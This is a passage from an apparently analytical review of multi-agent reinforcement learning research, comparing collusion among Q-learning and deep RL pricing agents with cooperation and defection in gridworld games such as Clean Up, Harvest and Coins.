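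Total return is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a high total can reflect one agent's failure to learn, much as high prices can reflect a failure to learn to undercut. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found that some groups in Harvest scored very high because one of the five agents had failed to learn to pick apples, so the orchard lasted longer. They discarded those runs.

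The mismatch affects the comparison most when scores fall in the middle of the range. A return of zero in Clean Up is a failure on any scale, and the rough conversion for Coins puts its selfish agents well below the pricing agents. For games such as Coop Mining, the published scores aren't enough to tell whether selfish agents cooperate less than the pricing agents do.

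## Do the size of the game and the length of training explain the difference?

A firm in the pricing duopoly has a table of 3,375 cells and up to several million periods to fill it, while a player in Clean Up can encounter more arrangements of tiles than any table could hold. The pricing agents may cooperate because their game is small enough to learn properly, and the gridworld agents might cooperate too if they trained for longer.

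A tabular learner updates one cell of its table per period, so its estimate of a price's value in a given state depends on how often it has tried that price there. Doubling the size of the table or halving the length of training cuts the average number of tries per cell in half.

### Finer price grids

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of prices in the duopoly from 15 to 200 and kept the price range and training length (2 million steps) fixed. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents at each of four grid sizes. With $n$ prices, an agent has $n^2$ states and $n$ actions, so its table has $n^3$ cells.

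| Prices | Cells per agent | Steps per cell | Random tries per cell (estimate) | Mean price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.23 |

Steps per cell is 2 million divided by the number of cells. It overstates how often an agent tries a typical cell, because most steps come late in the run, when exploration has faded and play stays within a few states. The fourth column estimates how many times an agent reaches each cell through random exploration alone. I scaled this estimate down from the figure of about 20 in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, assuming that exploration fades at the same rate. With 50 prices, an agent tries the average cell this way about once every two runs, and with 200 prices it almost never does.

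Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expected this decline, because a larger table spreads the same exploration over more cells. But the sweep can't separate the effect of the game's size from that of training, since agents on finer grids also get fewer training steps per cell. To keep 593 steps per cell, the agents would need about 74 million steps with 50 prices, 593 million with 100 and 4.7 billion with 200, and their exploration would have to fade proportionally more slowly. Without such runs, the low prices on fine grids could mean that collusion is hard in large games, or only that these agents had barely begun to learn.

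### A floor near the starting price

The index stops falling at about 0.23, and its standard deviation across pairs drops from 0.13 with 15 prices to below 0.003 with 100 and 200. If learning had produced these prices, a thousand pairs with different random histories would probably vary more.

The agents may have stayed near the price they started from. Calvano and colleagues set the initial values as if the rival priced at random, so an untrained agent charges the best reply to such a rival. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) used the same starting values on a grid of 33 prices. Its agents started at the 11th price, a quarter of the way from the Nash price (the 6th) to the monopoly price (the 26th). Under the demand formula, the exact best reply to a randomly pricing rival is about 1.58, an index of 0.234. The nearest available prices have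 an index of about 0.24 on the 100-price grid and 0.23 on the 200-price grid, the same as the two values in the table.

This is an inference, and it assumes that the sweep used Calvano and colleagues' starting values. The agents probably don't stay at exactly 1.58. The starting value of that price corresponds to a profit of about 0.315 per period, but two firms that both charge 1.58 earn only about 0.265 each. The value therefore drops once the agents use the price, and they move to a neighbouring price whose starting value is almost the same. A fine grid has dozens of such neighbours, so the agents could spend most of the run moving among prices near 1.58.

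Calvano and colleagues tried other initial values at 15 prices and found that the starting point hardly matters. Repeating those trials at 200 prices would test the inference, because the floor should move with the initial values if the inference is right. At 50 prices, with 16 steps per cell, the agents had moved some way from the start, to 0.33.

An agent that has learned nothing can also look fairly collusive on the profit scale. In Arslan and colleagues' market, the profit gain is 0.39 when two agents charge the starting price and 0.378 when agents price at random. Results below about 0.4 are therefore weak evidence that learning raised profits, even when they are well above the Nash level.

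Arslan and colleagues' design also gives a hint about whether the number of prices or the number of cells matters more. A full table for 33 prices would have 35,937 cells, but their agents sort each of last period's prices into one of four ranges, which leaves at most 693. Every agent collects 64,000 experiences, or more than 90 per cell. A full table would get fewer than two per cell. (A small language model is attached to each agent, but the table sets the price.) When the same two agents stay together, see each other's prices and can't send messages, their profit gain averages 0.67 over training. This corresponds to an index a little below 0.5 if both firms charge the same price.

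So the agents can handle more possible prices if they have few enough states to learn about. The comparison with the sweep is loose, though, because Arslan and colleagues' agents also trained for less time and explored on a different schedule.

### Learners that generalise

A neural network doesn't need to visit every cell. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) put soft actor-critic agents into Calvano and colleagues' duopoly and let them charge any price within the usual range. Soft actor-critic is a policy gradient method that trains a critic network to estimate the value of each price and an actor network that outputs a probability distribution over prices given last period's prices.

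A tabular agent treats 1.78 and 1.82 as unrelated options, but when the critic learns what 1.78 earned, it also shifts its estimate for 1.82, because the same weights produce both. Each agent with a critic also reuses its experience, storing up to 100,000 past periods and learning from a random sample of 128 after every new one. Over 50,000 periods, that gives about 6.4 million learning samples, more than the number of cell updates in the 2-million-step runs above. The method also keeps some randomness in the prices throughout training.

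Across 100 runs, prices first fell towards the Nash level and then rose. After 50,000 periods, Frick froze the agents and forced price cuts of the kind Calvano and colleagues had used. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the cases he tested. In those cases the rival punished for one period, and the two agents then matched each other at gradually higher prices until they returned to the prices they had charged before the cut. Of the cuts that were unprofitable when made once, 83 per cent were still unprofitable when the agent repeated them for five periods.

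If a period lasts an hour, 50,000 periods take just under six years, while the million or so that Q-learning needs would take more than a century. Frick mainly aimed to shorten the training time, since a firm could hardly wait a century for its software to learn.

The 36 per cent is weak evidence of punishment, because 41 per cent of deviations were already unprofitable after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the Nash level. An agent that charges close to the Nash price is close to its best one-period reply, so a forced deviation changes almost nothing and the gain can be positive or negative. The share fell to 29 per cent at 30,000 periods and then rose to 36, but the confidence intervals for those two figures overlap. The price paths after a deviation are better evidence, although Frick shows them only for the cases that passed the test. Profitable deviations typically gained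 a few thousandths or hundredths of a per cent.

The average profit gain was about 30 per cent, and individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. Frick puts the gain from uniformly random pricing at 40 per cent, so the typical run did worse than random pricing. About one run in ten exceeded 50 per cent. With three firms the average was about 25 per cent, and with four firms the agents needed about 100,000 periods before punishments made a sizeable share of deviations unprofitable.

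Even so, the result shows that a large action space need not prevent collusion when the learner generalises. With a continuous range of prices, a table would need infinitely many cells, yet some pairs learned to keep prices up and punish cuts in a twentieth of the time that tabular agents take. Frick also reports that PPO, the algorithm in the recent gridworld work, reached profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods. It priced high whatever the rival charged and didn't punish price cuts.

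Frick's experiment shows that agents can collude even when they have many possible actions. But his agents still observe only two numbers, the last price of each firm. Gridworlds are large because of how much the agents observe, which his experiment doesn't test.

### Longer training in the pricing game

Counting visits per cell leaves out what the rival was doing at the time. Frick points out that if both agents explored permanently, they could visit each of the 3,375 cells 20 times on average in 67,500 periods. But they could not learn to collude that way. A rival that prices at random doesn't punish anyone, so the best reply to it isn't collusive. The agents also need a long stretch in which both mostly follow what they have learned, which is why the pricing experiments run for about a million periods.

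Once exploration has ended, extra periods add little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran one pair of agents with 15 prices for 10 million steps, five times the usual length, and the price index was again 0.64. At Calvano and colleagues' rate of decay, an agent makes about 250,000 random choices, 98 per cent of them in the first million periods, so a longer run adds little experience of prices the agent has stopped charging. Agents explore more when the decay is slower, but the profit gain stayed high across the range of decay rates that Calvano and colleagues tried.

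Permanent exploration is a greater threat to high prices. In *Memoryless algorithmic collusion: Sure to fail, slow to fall*, Xu and Zhao (2026) conclude that collusion between agents without memory is certain to break down, but slowly. This fits Dolgopolov's result, described under the second view.

The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example suggests why the fall can be slow. The agent in that example has a learning rate of 0.15 and needs five exploratory defections, or about 1,000 rounds, before it prefers defecting. With a learning rate of 0.01, it needs 74, or about 15,000 rounds.

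The slower learner is also less likely to get far ahead of its partner, which is what made cooperation collapse in the example. When each agent has made about 5 experiments, their counts typically differ by about 3, or 60 per cent of the number needed. After about 74 experiments each, the typical difference is 12, or 16 per cent. Cooperation among slow learners should therefore recover from most breakdowns and end only after an unusually lopsided run of experiments. If exploration never stops, such a run will eventually occur.

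Agents with memory could resist this, because they can punish a rival for experimenting. But they can also forget what they learned about punishment. Frick's agents tended to keep a reward-punishment scheme once they had learned it, until their stored experience consisted entirely of identical periods, with no price wars left to learn from. Arslan and colleagues likewise find that when rivals can see each other's prices, the extra profit from keeping one partner shrinks with longer training.

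None of this suggests that the pricing agents collude because they trained longer. Extra periods without exploration leave their prices unchanged, and extra exploration eventually lowers them, at least when the agents have no memory.

### Size in the gridworlds

A SocialJax agent sees 121 tiles. Even if each tile could hold only two things, there would be about $2.7 \times 10^{36}$ possible views, and a training run of any length would cover a negligible fraction of them, so steps per cell is not a useful measure here. Gridworld agents have fewer actions than pricing agents, however. Leibo and colleagues gave their agents eight, and a player in Coins has six, compared with 15 or more prices in the pricing game.

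Size alone doesn't make these agents defect. In Coins, Guo and colleagues also trained agents with the same views and the same type of network on a common reward, and these took almost none of the other player's coins, so the network can tell the colours apart and act on the difference.

Size could still have a subtler effect, because a larger observation space could make the conditional strategy harder to find even when the cooperative behaviour itself is easy. An agent with a common reward can leave the other player's coins alone without paying attention to how the other player behaves. A selfish agent needs a reason to leave them alone, which on the first view is that the other player would retaliate. To learn this, it has to connect taking a coin with a loss that may come many steps later, when its observation looks quite different. In the duopoly, the retaliation arrives in the next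 period and always shows up in the same two numbers.

Experiments that varied the agents' networks and memories give mixed evidence on this question. Larger networks made Leibo and colleagues' agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, as described under the third view. Agents that stored their last million experiences defected less in both games than agents that stored their last 100,000. Leibo and colleagues' explanation, which doesn't involve retaliation, is that the agents with larger memories had more experience of the other agent's policy. They say this helped agents dodge the beam in Gathering and gave them more opportunity to learn to hunt together in Wolfpack.

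### How long gridworld agents train

Gridworld runs are much longer than pricing runs when measured in steps. The table gives three training budgets, with episode counts based on a standard length of 1,000 steps.

| Study | Steps | Episodes | Outcome for selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | 40 million | 40,000 | Aggressive when apples are scarce |
| Guo and colleagues, Clean Up | 300 million | 300,000 | Return of 0 |
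| Agapiou and colleagues, Clean Up | 1 billion per agent | About 1 million | Not significantly better than random play |

The shortest of these runs is 20 times as long as the 2-million-step pricing runs, and the longest is 500 times as long. But a gridworld step and a pricing period are different units. In each pricing period, a firm makes one complete choice between cooperating and undercutting and immediately sees the resulting profit. In Clean Up, a single step might move a player one tile towards the river. In Leibo and colleagues' payoff matrix for Gathering, a whole episode accordingly counts as one play of the game.

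Counted in episodes, the gridworld agents have had less practice than the pricing agents. The Gathering agents train for 40,000 episodes, and at the corresponding point in the pricing experiment, agents still choose at random about 85 per cent of the time. Even the billion-step runs come to about a million episodes, roughly the length of a pricing session. The fairest count lies somewhere between steps and episodes, because agents also learn from the rewards within an episode. Raw step counts are therefore not enough to conclude that gridworld agents have trained long enough.

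How behaviour changes during training is more informative, and the change is mostly away from cooperation. In Gathering, when learning changed how often agents used the beam, they almost always used it more. Perolat and colleagues' orchard was healthy before the agents had learned to harvest, and it recovered later because they used beams on each other. Stopping training earlier would have made these agents look more cooperative, and nothing in these results suggests that they were about to learn restraint.

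Guo and colleagues' selfish agents also ended with nearly the same return in every run. The standard deviation, rounded to the nearest whole number, was 0 in Clean Up and Harvest and 5 in Coins, where the mean was 39. If the agents had still been slowly learning to cooperate, some runs would probably have been further along than others. In Harvest, the agents seem to have settled. In Clean Up, the returns were all about zero, which would also happen if no run had ever discovered that cleaning leads to reward. Those agents could therefore still be close to where they started, as the pricing agents on the finest grids seem to be.

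Extra training is therefore most likely to help in Clean Up. If three agents happened to clean for long enough, they might reach something like the equilibrium with three cleaners from the earlier example. But a billion steps wasn't enough in Agapiou and colleagues' version. Starting on an easier version of the task may matter more than training for longer, since Willis and colleagues' selfish agents did clean after starting that way.

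In Coins, the agents find both kinds of behaviour easily, and longer training is more likely to make them better at taking the other player's coins. This would be quick to check, because SocialJax can run a billion steps of Coins in under three hours. The same job on Melting Pot 2.0 takes about 150 hours with one standard training library and about 1,300 with another. If the selfish return of 39 fell towards zero over several billion steps, the agents would have been partly cooperative only because they hadn't finished learning. If it rose, training length would account for at least part of the gap between Coins and the pricing game.

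## Do visible rivals and known culprits explain the difference?

On the first view, three features of the pricing duopoly help agents punish each other: each agent sees its rival's last price, knows who set it, and meets the same rival in every period. A player in Commons Harvest can usually rely on only the last of these.

The duopoly always combines visible prices, an unchanging opponent and only two firms, so we can't tell from its high prices which of these matters. To find out, researchers have hidden prices, swapped opponents and added firms.

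### Same partner or a new one

Arslan and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on this in September 2026. Before collecting data, they registered their hypotheses, their statistics and a frozen copy of their code. They took the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, with 33 prices, and varied three conditions:

- **Partner.** Four agents take part. Either A always trades with B and C with D, or the four are paired again at random whenever an episode ends, which happens after 50 rounds on average.
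- **Visibility.** An agent either sees its rival's last price or doesn't.
- **Messages.** Agents can send each other a few words per round, or they can't.

The resulting eight combinations each ran five times for 8,000 rounds, which gives twenty pairs of runs that differ in whether agents keep their partner. The messages were useless because agents sent nearly the same sentence regardless of market conditions.

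Keeping one partner raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 0.27, with a rise in all twenty pairs of runs. This was the main registered result. Most of the findings about visibility come from comparisons that Arslan and colleagues chose after seeing data, so chance could more easily have produced those findings.

| Effect of keeping one partner | Estimate | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
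| Profit gain, averaged over training | +0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Registered |
| Retaliation beyond a best reply (price steps × rounds) | +1.5 | −1.5 to 4.8 | Registered, inconclusive |
| Resting price, as a share of the Nash-to-monopoly range | +0.17 | 0.12 to 0.22 | Post hoc |
| The same, rival's price hidden | +0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | Post hoc |
| Profit gain at the end of training, price hidden | +0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | Post hoc |
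| Profit gain at the end of training, price visible | +0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 | Post hoc |

When agents couldn't see their rival's price, keeping the same partner raised the resting price (the price a trained pair settles on) from 1.58 to 1.66, the same increase as overall. An agent that can't see a price cut can't punish it, so punishment can't explain this rise. These prices weren't an equilibrium either. For 80 per cent of the starting points that Arslan and colleagues tried with permanent partners, a cut of four price steps (about 0.09) immediately increased profit and the rival did not respond.

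This agrees with what Conjeaud and Asker and colleagues found for agents without memory.

### When the advantage fades

When agents could see their rival's price, the advantage of a permanent partner shrank during training because the rematched agents caught up. In an exploratory extension, Arslan and colleagues trained plain tabular Q-learners for a million rounds. The final profit gains were as follows.

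| | Same partner throughout | Partners rematched |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's price visible | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.68 | −0.09 |

Either a visible rival or a permanent partner was enough for a profit gain of about two thirds. With neither, the agents ended slightly below the Nash profit. Arslan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the value tables from their main experiment for a million rounds, with gains of 0.86 and 0.79 in the top row and 0.65 and 0.06 in the bottom row.

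The rematched agents with visible rivals may have learned to punish. They showed a price cut followed by recovery at 81 per cent of the points tested, compared with 20 per cent for permanent partners. A pairing lasts about 50 rounds, and the price wars in Calvano and colleagues' experiments lasted only five to seven periods, so retaliating against a temporary partner can still be profitable. Theorists have also shown that strangers can cooperate through community enforcement, in which a cheated player defects against whoever it meets next. This enforcement requires players to see what others did to them, which hidden prices prevent.

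Hiding the price also shrinks the agent's table, as Arslan and colleagues note, so the comparison between the two rows mixes the effects of visibility and table size.

### Why a permanent partner would help without punishment

Arslan and colleagues suggest the explanation is spontaneous coupling, the link between two learners' value estimates described under the second view. They proposed it after seeing four of the five blocks of runs, then committed to predictions before testing it.

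With only two agents in the population, rematching always returns the same partner, and the effect disappeared, as predicted. The estimate over 25 further blocks was −0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.02. Rematching with a probability of only one in four per episode lowered the profit gain as much as full rematching did.

Because of a programming error, each agent in one variant had about three permanent partners in different markets. These agents' profit gain was only 0.05 above that of fully rematched agents, compared with 0.23 for agents with one permanent partner. The number of partners therefore seems to matter more than how long a partnership lasts, although with five blocks the interval for three partners runs from −0.07 to 0.17.

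An explanation other than coupling also fits. An agent that meets several partners may learn the best reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than the behaviour of a single cooperative partner. Coupling should also make partners' value tables resemble each other more than the tables of agents that never met. Partners' tables were more alike, but when prices were hidden, about half of the resemblance also appeared between agents that had never met.

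In another registered test, Arslan and colleagues froze the agents that had kept one partner and paired them with a different agent. The profit gain fell by 0.18 on average. A post hoc comparison found a fall of 0.33 with visible prices and 0.02 with hidden ones. Agents that can't see their rival's prices can't adapt to them, so a new partner hardly changes what they charge. This fits Eschenbaum and colleagues' finding that collusion survived a change of partner when agents remembered only their own last price.

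### How much retaliation is just a best reply?

When a rival cuts its price, a firm that cares only about this period's profit will usually cut its own price too. In the forced-deviation test, this can look like punishment. In the earlier example, both firms charge 1.78 and the test forces one down to 1.60. By the demand formula, the most profitable price against a rival at 1.78 is about 1.60, and against a rival at 1.60 it is about 1.53. A firm that only plays best replies would therefore lower its price by nearly 0.08. The rival in Calvano and colleagues' experiment lowered its price by 0.24, from 1.78 to 1.54, so the best-reply effect accounts for about a third of the response.

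A rival that stopped cooperating and maximised only its immediate profit would move to 1.53, almost exactly where the actual rival went. But Calvano and colleagues' rival fell to about 1.54 even after small cuts. The most profitable immediate reply to a cut to 1.74 is about 1.59, so short-term profit seeking doesn't explain the whole reaction to small cuts.

Arslan and colleagues corrected for this. They compared the rival's prices after a forced cut with its prices in an identical market without the cut, summed the differences over 25 rounds, and subtracted the response of a firm that only plays best replies.

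At starting points where the rival could see the price cut, best replies accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment in three of the four combinations with visible prices. In the fourth, with rematched partners and messages, the best-reply effect was larger than the whole response. This correction is exploratory and concerns how to read the test. It doesn't show that any remainder is punishment, because an agent could react strongly to a price cut for other reasons.

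In 43 per cent of the cases with visible prices, the forced cut kept the price within the same range, out of the four that the agents distinguish. The rival never reacted to these cuts, which lowers the estimate of retaliation. The experiment also did not settle the registered question of whether permanent partners retaliate more than rematched ones. It had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect that Arslan and colleagues considered important.

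### Punishing a low market price

When demand is deterministic, an agent can work out a rival's hidden price exactly from its own sales. Arslan and colleagues tested this setting in another exploratory experiment, replacing the trained agents with untrained language models that read a record of their own recent prices, sales and profits. Qwen2.5 models with a permanent partner again earned much more than rematched ones, while two other model families priced high whether or not they were rematched.

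In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explained how firms could use such indirect evidence to collude. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see the resulting market price. Demand varies at random, so a low price may mean that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak. Firms respond to any price below a threshold with a temporary price war. They have to do this even when demand was weak, because otherwise a firm could overproduce and blame the low price on demand. Firms can therefore punish overproduction without identifying who did it, but they also lose profits in price wars when no one has overproduced.

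*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Q-learners could find such a strategy. Two firms each choose one of 15 outputs from 70 to 105. The market price is the demand level minus their total output, and demand is equally likely to be 290 or 310. Output per firm is 100 in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 75 under joint monopoly. Agents see only last period's price. A price of 130 could follow weak demand with both firms producing 80, or strong demand with one firm producing 80 and the other 100.

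The agents still reached a profit gain of 76 per cent. To separate the effects of hidden outputs and random demand, Calzolari and colleagues ran all four combinations.

| Profit gain | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's output visible | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Only the market price visible | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Random demand lowered the agents' profit gain by 4.4 points when they could see outputs and by 13.4 points when they could see only the price. The difference, about 9 points, is the estimated loss from being unable to tell a rival's overproduction from weak demand. When shocks were much larger, with five demand levels between 250 and 350, the profit gain was 84 per cent when agents saw outputs and 72 per cent when they saw only the price.

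With constant demand, hiding outputs raised the profit gain. The price still reveals the rival's output in that case, and the table has 555 cells instead of 3,375, so agents try each cell more often. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that this extra experience, or the simplicity of the resulting strategies, helps the agents coordinate.

### A price war without a clock

An agent that remembers only one price can't count how long a price war has lasted. If it produced more whenever the price was low, its extra output would keep the price low, and the war would never end. On average, the trained agents instead raised their output a little when the price was low, and by less as the price recovered.

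For example, suppose demand stays at 300 and each firm produces 80 units if the last price was 140, and a quarter of a unit more for every point it was below that. If the price drops to 120, both firms produce 85 and the next price is 130. They then produce 82.5, which brings the price to 135, and the gap between the price and 140 keeps halving. If each firm had added more than half a unit per point, the price would have fallen further each time.

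To test the response directly, Calzolari and colleagues forced one trained agent to increase its output. The other agent produced more in return, and outputs gradually returned to their old level. The reaction was weaker when demand was high and the resulting price was therefore easier to mistake for the effect of ordinary weak demand.

This evidence is harder to explain as a best reply than the evidence from pricing games. When firms choose quantities, the best reply to a rival that produces more is to produce less. With average demand at 300, the best reply falls from 110 to 100 when the rival's output rises from 80 to 100. The trained agents instead produced more when their rival did. They could still be falling back on a fairly competitive output whenever the price looks unfamiliar. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the same suspicion about pricing agents in their audit.

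These strategies also depended on the partner. When Calzolari and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and turned exploration off, the profit gain fell from 75 to about 40 per cent. It then rose above 60 per cent within a few thousand periods as the agents adapted.

The information a firm observes may also trigger accidental price wars. Ye (2025) found this in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* when only one of two firms could observe demand.

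### More firms

In a market with three or four sellers, an agent that sees every price can still tell which seller cut its price. But retaliation is less precise, because a lower price takes customers from every rival, including those that kept their prices high. If that imprecision ruins cooperation, profits should fall as firms are added. Calvano and colleagues found that they do, but adding firms also makes their agents' tables far larger.

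| Firms | Profit gain, all prices visible | Table cells | Profit gain, only the market price visible | Table cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 3,375 | 76% | 555 |
| 3 | 64% | 50,625 | 73% | about 765 |
| 4 | 56% | 759,375 | 67% | about 975 |

The left half shows the pricing game, and the right half shows Calzolari and colleagues' quantity game. In the last column, the values for three and four firms are estimates that assume 15 outputs per firm and the same two demand levels.

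Adding firms lowers the profit gain by 29 points in the pricing game but by only about 10 in the quantity game, even though agents in the quantity game can't tell which rival overproduced and sometimes can't tell whether any did. The comparison is rough because the games differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the decline in the pricing game comes from the size of the table. Calvano and colleagues give direct evidence for this. When they slowed the decay of exploration to partly make up for the larger table and lowered the learning rate to match, the profit gain with three firms rose from 64 to about 75 per cent.

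The incentive to cooperate weakens with more firms, but not enough to rule out collusion. The lowest discount factor at which grim trigger sustains the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two firms to about 0.49 with three and 0.56 with four, still far below the agents' 0.95. In Calvano and colleagues' three-firm experiments, the punishments were usually longer and harsher than with two firms.

In these markets, knowing who defected gives an agent no extra way to respond, because it can punish only by lowering its price or raising its output, which affects everyone. That knowledge is more useful when an agent can punish a specific player, as with the beams in some gridworlds.

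### What a gridworld player can see

In Commons Harvest: Open, Guo and colleagues found that a single defector is enough to severely reduce the other players' returns, because it takes the last apple in a patch. The cooperators in this test had learned under a common reward. They tended to hold back even more when a defector was present, and did nothing to discourage it. In the Closed version, it took more than one defector to do severe damage, because a lone defector that has stripped one room has to find the entrance to the other before it can strip that one too.

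The damage also takes time to appear. An empty tile grows a new apple after 40 steps on average if three or more apples are nearby, but after 1,000 steps, the length of a whole episode, if only one is. When a player strips most of a patch, the others therefore lose apples over hundreds of steps, and by then that player may have long since left the area they can see. Regrowth is also random, so a tile can be bare because of bad luck, just as a price can be low because of weak demand.

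Green and Porter's solution would work less well in Harvest than in a market. Players could start over-harvesting whenever apples become scarce, without having to identify the culprit. But they see different patches of the orchard, so some would punish while others still cooperated. Firms all see the same price, so they can start and end a price war together. Over-harvesting would also strip patches for good, while a price war does no lasting damage.

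Willis and colleagues found that only small groups of selfish agents kept the orchard alive. This may be because it is easier to work out who took the apples when there are fewer players, which would support attribution. But players in small groups also bear more of the damage themselves, which gives them a reason to hold back even if nobody can identify or punish them.

Coins provides the strongest evidence that visible rivals and known culprits don't fully explain the difference. Each player has only one other player to blame and, when Guo and colleagues trained separate networks, presumably kept the same partner throughout. Selfish agents still ended with a return of only 39. In the pricing experiments, a permanent partner was enough to raise prices even when its price was hidden. If a permanent partner were also enough to produce cooperation in gridworlds, the players in Coins should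 cooperate more than they do.

### The missing gridworld experiment

A seller needs some signal of what its rival did before it can punish, but it can end up with high prices without one. So even if limited vision explains why gridworld agents don't punish, it doesn't explain why they don't cooperate without punishment. The existing gridworld studies can't separate the effect of visibility from the effect of the number of players, because in the games with many players, agents also have limited views and damage is hard to trace to whoever caused it.

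The most helpful experiment would pair two agents permanently and show each of them the whole map, along with a record of who took what over the last few steps, as suggested earlier for Coins. Researchers could run this in Coins and in a two-player version of Harvest, then remove one feature at a time, as Arslan and colleagues did. They would hide the record, shrink the view back to a window, or rematch the players after each episode. They could also force a trained agent to take its partner's coins for a while and check whether the partner retaliates and later stops.

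If the return in Coins rose well above 39 with the record and fell when researchers removed the record, attribution would explain part of the contrast. If the return stayed near 39 in every version, something other than attribution would have to explain it. The experiment should include Q-learning agents as well as the usual policy gradient agents, since policy gradient learners failed to collude even in Arslan and colleagues' fully visible market.

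## Do unchanging games and noise-free payoffs explain the difference?

In the pricing duopoly, a price cut changes only the price on record. The next period has the same 15 possible prices, customers and profit formula. The payoffs also contain no noise, so an agent that charges 1.60 against a rival at 1.78 earns the same profit every time. If its profit at 1.60 changes, the rival must have changed its price.

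In Commons Harvest, eating an apple may be harmless at one moment and destroy a patch at the next, and apples grow back at random times. A player therefore has to learn about a changing and partly random resource while also learning about six other players. Either the changes or the randomness could be what prevents cooperation.

### Delay and depletion

When a firm undercuts its rival, the rival can respond in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the effect of that response on the firm's profit keeps 95 per cent of its value. A gridworld agent often has to wait much longer for the consequences of an action. A benefit 50 steps away keeps 61 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 and 8 per cent at 0.95.

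With a delay that long, the price war would no longer deter price cuts in the duopoly. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a forced price cut gained the agent about 0.035 immediately and cost it about 0.208 in discounted profit during the price war that followed. If the same war started 50 periods later, it would cost only about 0.016 in present value, so the price cut would be profitable.

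But depletion can also give a selfish agent a reason to hold back. Suppose three apples remain in a Harvest patch with ten empty tiles around them, and seven players eat whatever grows but leave those three. Each empty tile regrows with probability 0.025 per step, so 0.25 new apples appear per step. If someone eats one of the three and nobody lets the patch recover, there are eleven empty tiles, but each regrows with probability 0.005, so the rate falls to 0.055. Each player's share of the lost apples is worth about 2.8 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.5 at 0.95. Eating the apple is worth 1, so a selfish player does better to leave it at a discount factor of 0.99 but to eat it at 0.95.

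That calculation assumes that the other six leave the apple too. If one of them is going to take it anyway, a player gains nothing by leaving it. Overharvesting leaves fewer apples for later even if nobody retaliates, but this penalty falls on all the players, including those who held back. They also can't undo the damage once the last apple is gone.

### A market with limited stock and a closing date

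*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) studies a pricing game in which, as in gridworlds, the state changes as the agents act and play ends at a known time. In its example, two airlines on the same route each have 8,800 seats to sell in 20 steps, and unsold seats are worthless after that. The game uses the demand formula and parameters of Calvano and colleagues, scaled up to 1,000 potential customers per step. The agents observe the previous prices, both remaining stocks and the time. If one firm sells out, its customers turn to the other.

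Limited stock makes undercutting less attractive because a firm can't serve all the extra customers it would win. The competitive price therefore rises from 1.471 to 1.693, while the monopoly price stays at 1.925.

In theory, the closing date should rule out collusion. No one can punish a price cut in the last step, so both firms should compete then. Because they will compete in the last step whatever happens, neither firm can deter a price cut in the step before by threatening to punish it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. The agents also carry no memory between episodes, so they can't punish each other in a later one.

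Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of PPO agents and 100 pairs of deep Q-network (DQN) agents, with separate networks for the two firms. The PPO pairs played 1,000 episodes and the DQN pairs 50,000. Both types first learned to compete, while they were still exploring heavily and their rivals' prices were close to random. As exploration faded, prices rose gradually and together. Over the last tenth of training, the collusion index, a version of the profit gain that penalizes unequal profits, averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN.

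Like other middling profit gains, those scores don't by themselves show that learning raised profits. The 15 available prices run only from about 1.65 to 1.97, and by the demand formula two firms choosing among them at random would have a profit gain of roughly 0.5. The better evidence is that prices first fell to the competitive level and then rose above it.

Within an episode, DQN agents raised their prices step by step, then both cut them near the end, so they had learned that nobody can punish a late cut. They hadn't learned the rest of the backward induction argument, which Friedrich and colleagues think random exploration is unlikely to uncover. PPO agents instead started with high prices, gradually undercut each other, and returned to a collusive price by the end of the episode.

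When the researchers forced a DQN agent to cut its price at step 1 or step 9, the rival responded only slightly and both soon returned to their usual prices. The deviating agent broke even over the episode, and its rival lost 0.2 per cent. In the original duopoly, a forced cut costs the deviating agent 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit, so deterrence here is much weaker. The DQN agents did learn to lower their prices when a rival cuts, and they respond more strongly near the end of the episode. The PPO agents didn't seem to punish cuts much.

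Several variations show which features matter:

- Without stock limits, DQN agents colluded more, priced high from the first step and reacted more strongly to a forced cut.
- Longer episodes raised collusion for both algorithms. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the extra time for punishment.
- Hiding the clock lowered the index from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN.
- Hiding the rival's stock lowered each index by only 0.02.

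The changing stock made collusion harder but didn't prevent it, and a fixed end mattered mostly in the last few steps. Episode ends therefore don't look like a promising explanation for gridworld defection. Gridworld episodes are far longer than 20 steps, and in the Melting Pot version of Coins the episode ends at a random time, so agents have no known last step to reason backwards from.

However, the market differs from an orchard because each firm owns its stock, and a rival can't use it up. A firm that sells too fast even helps its rival, which gets the remaining customers. The experiment tests the effect of a changing state, but not of a shared resource that one player can ruin for the others.

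### When one defection damages the environment

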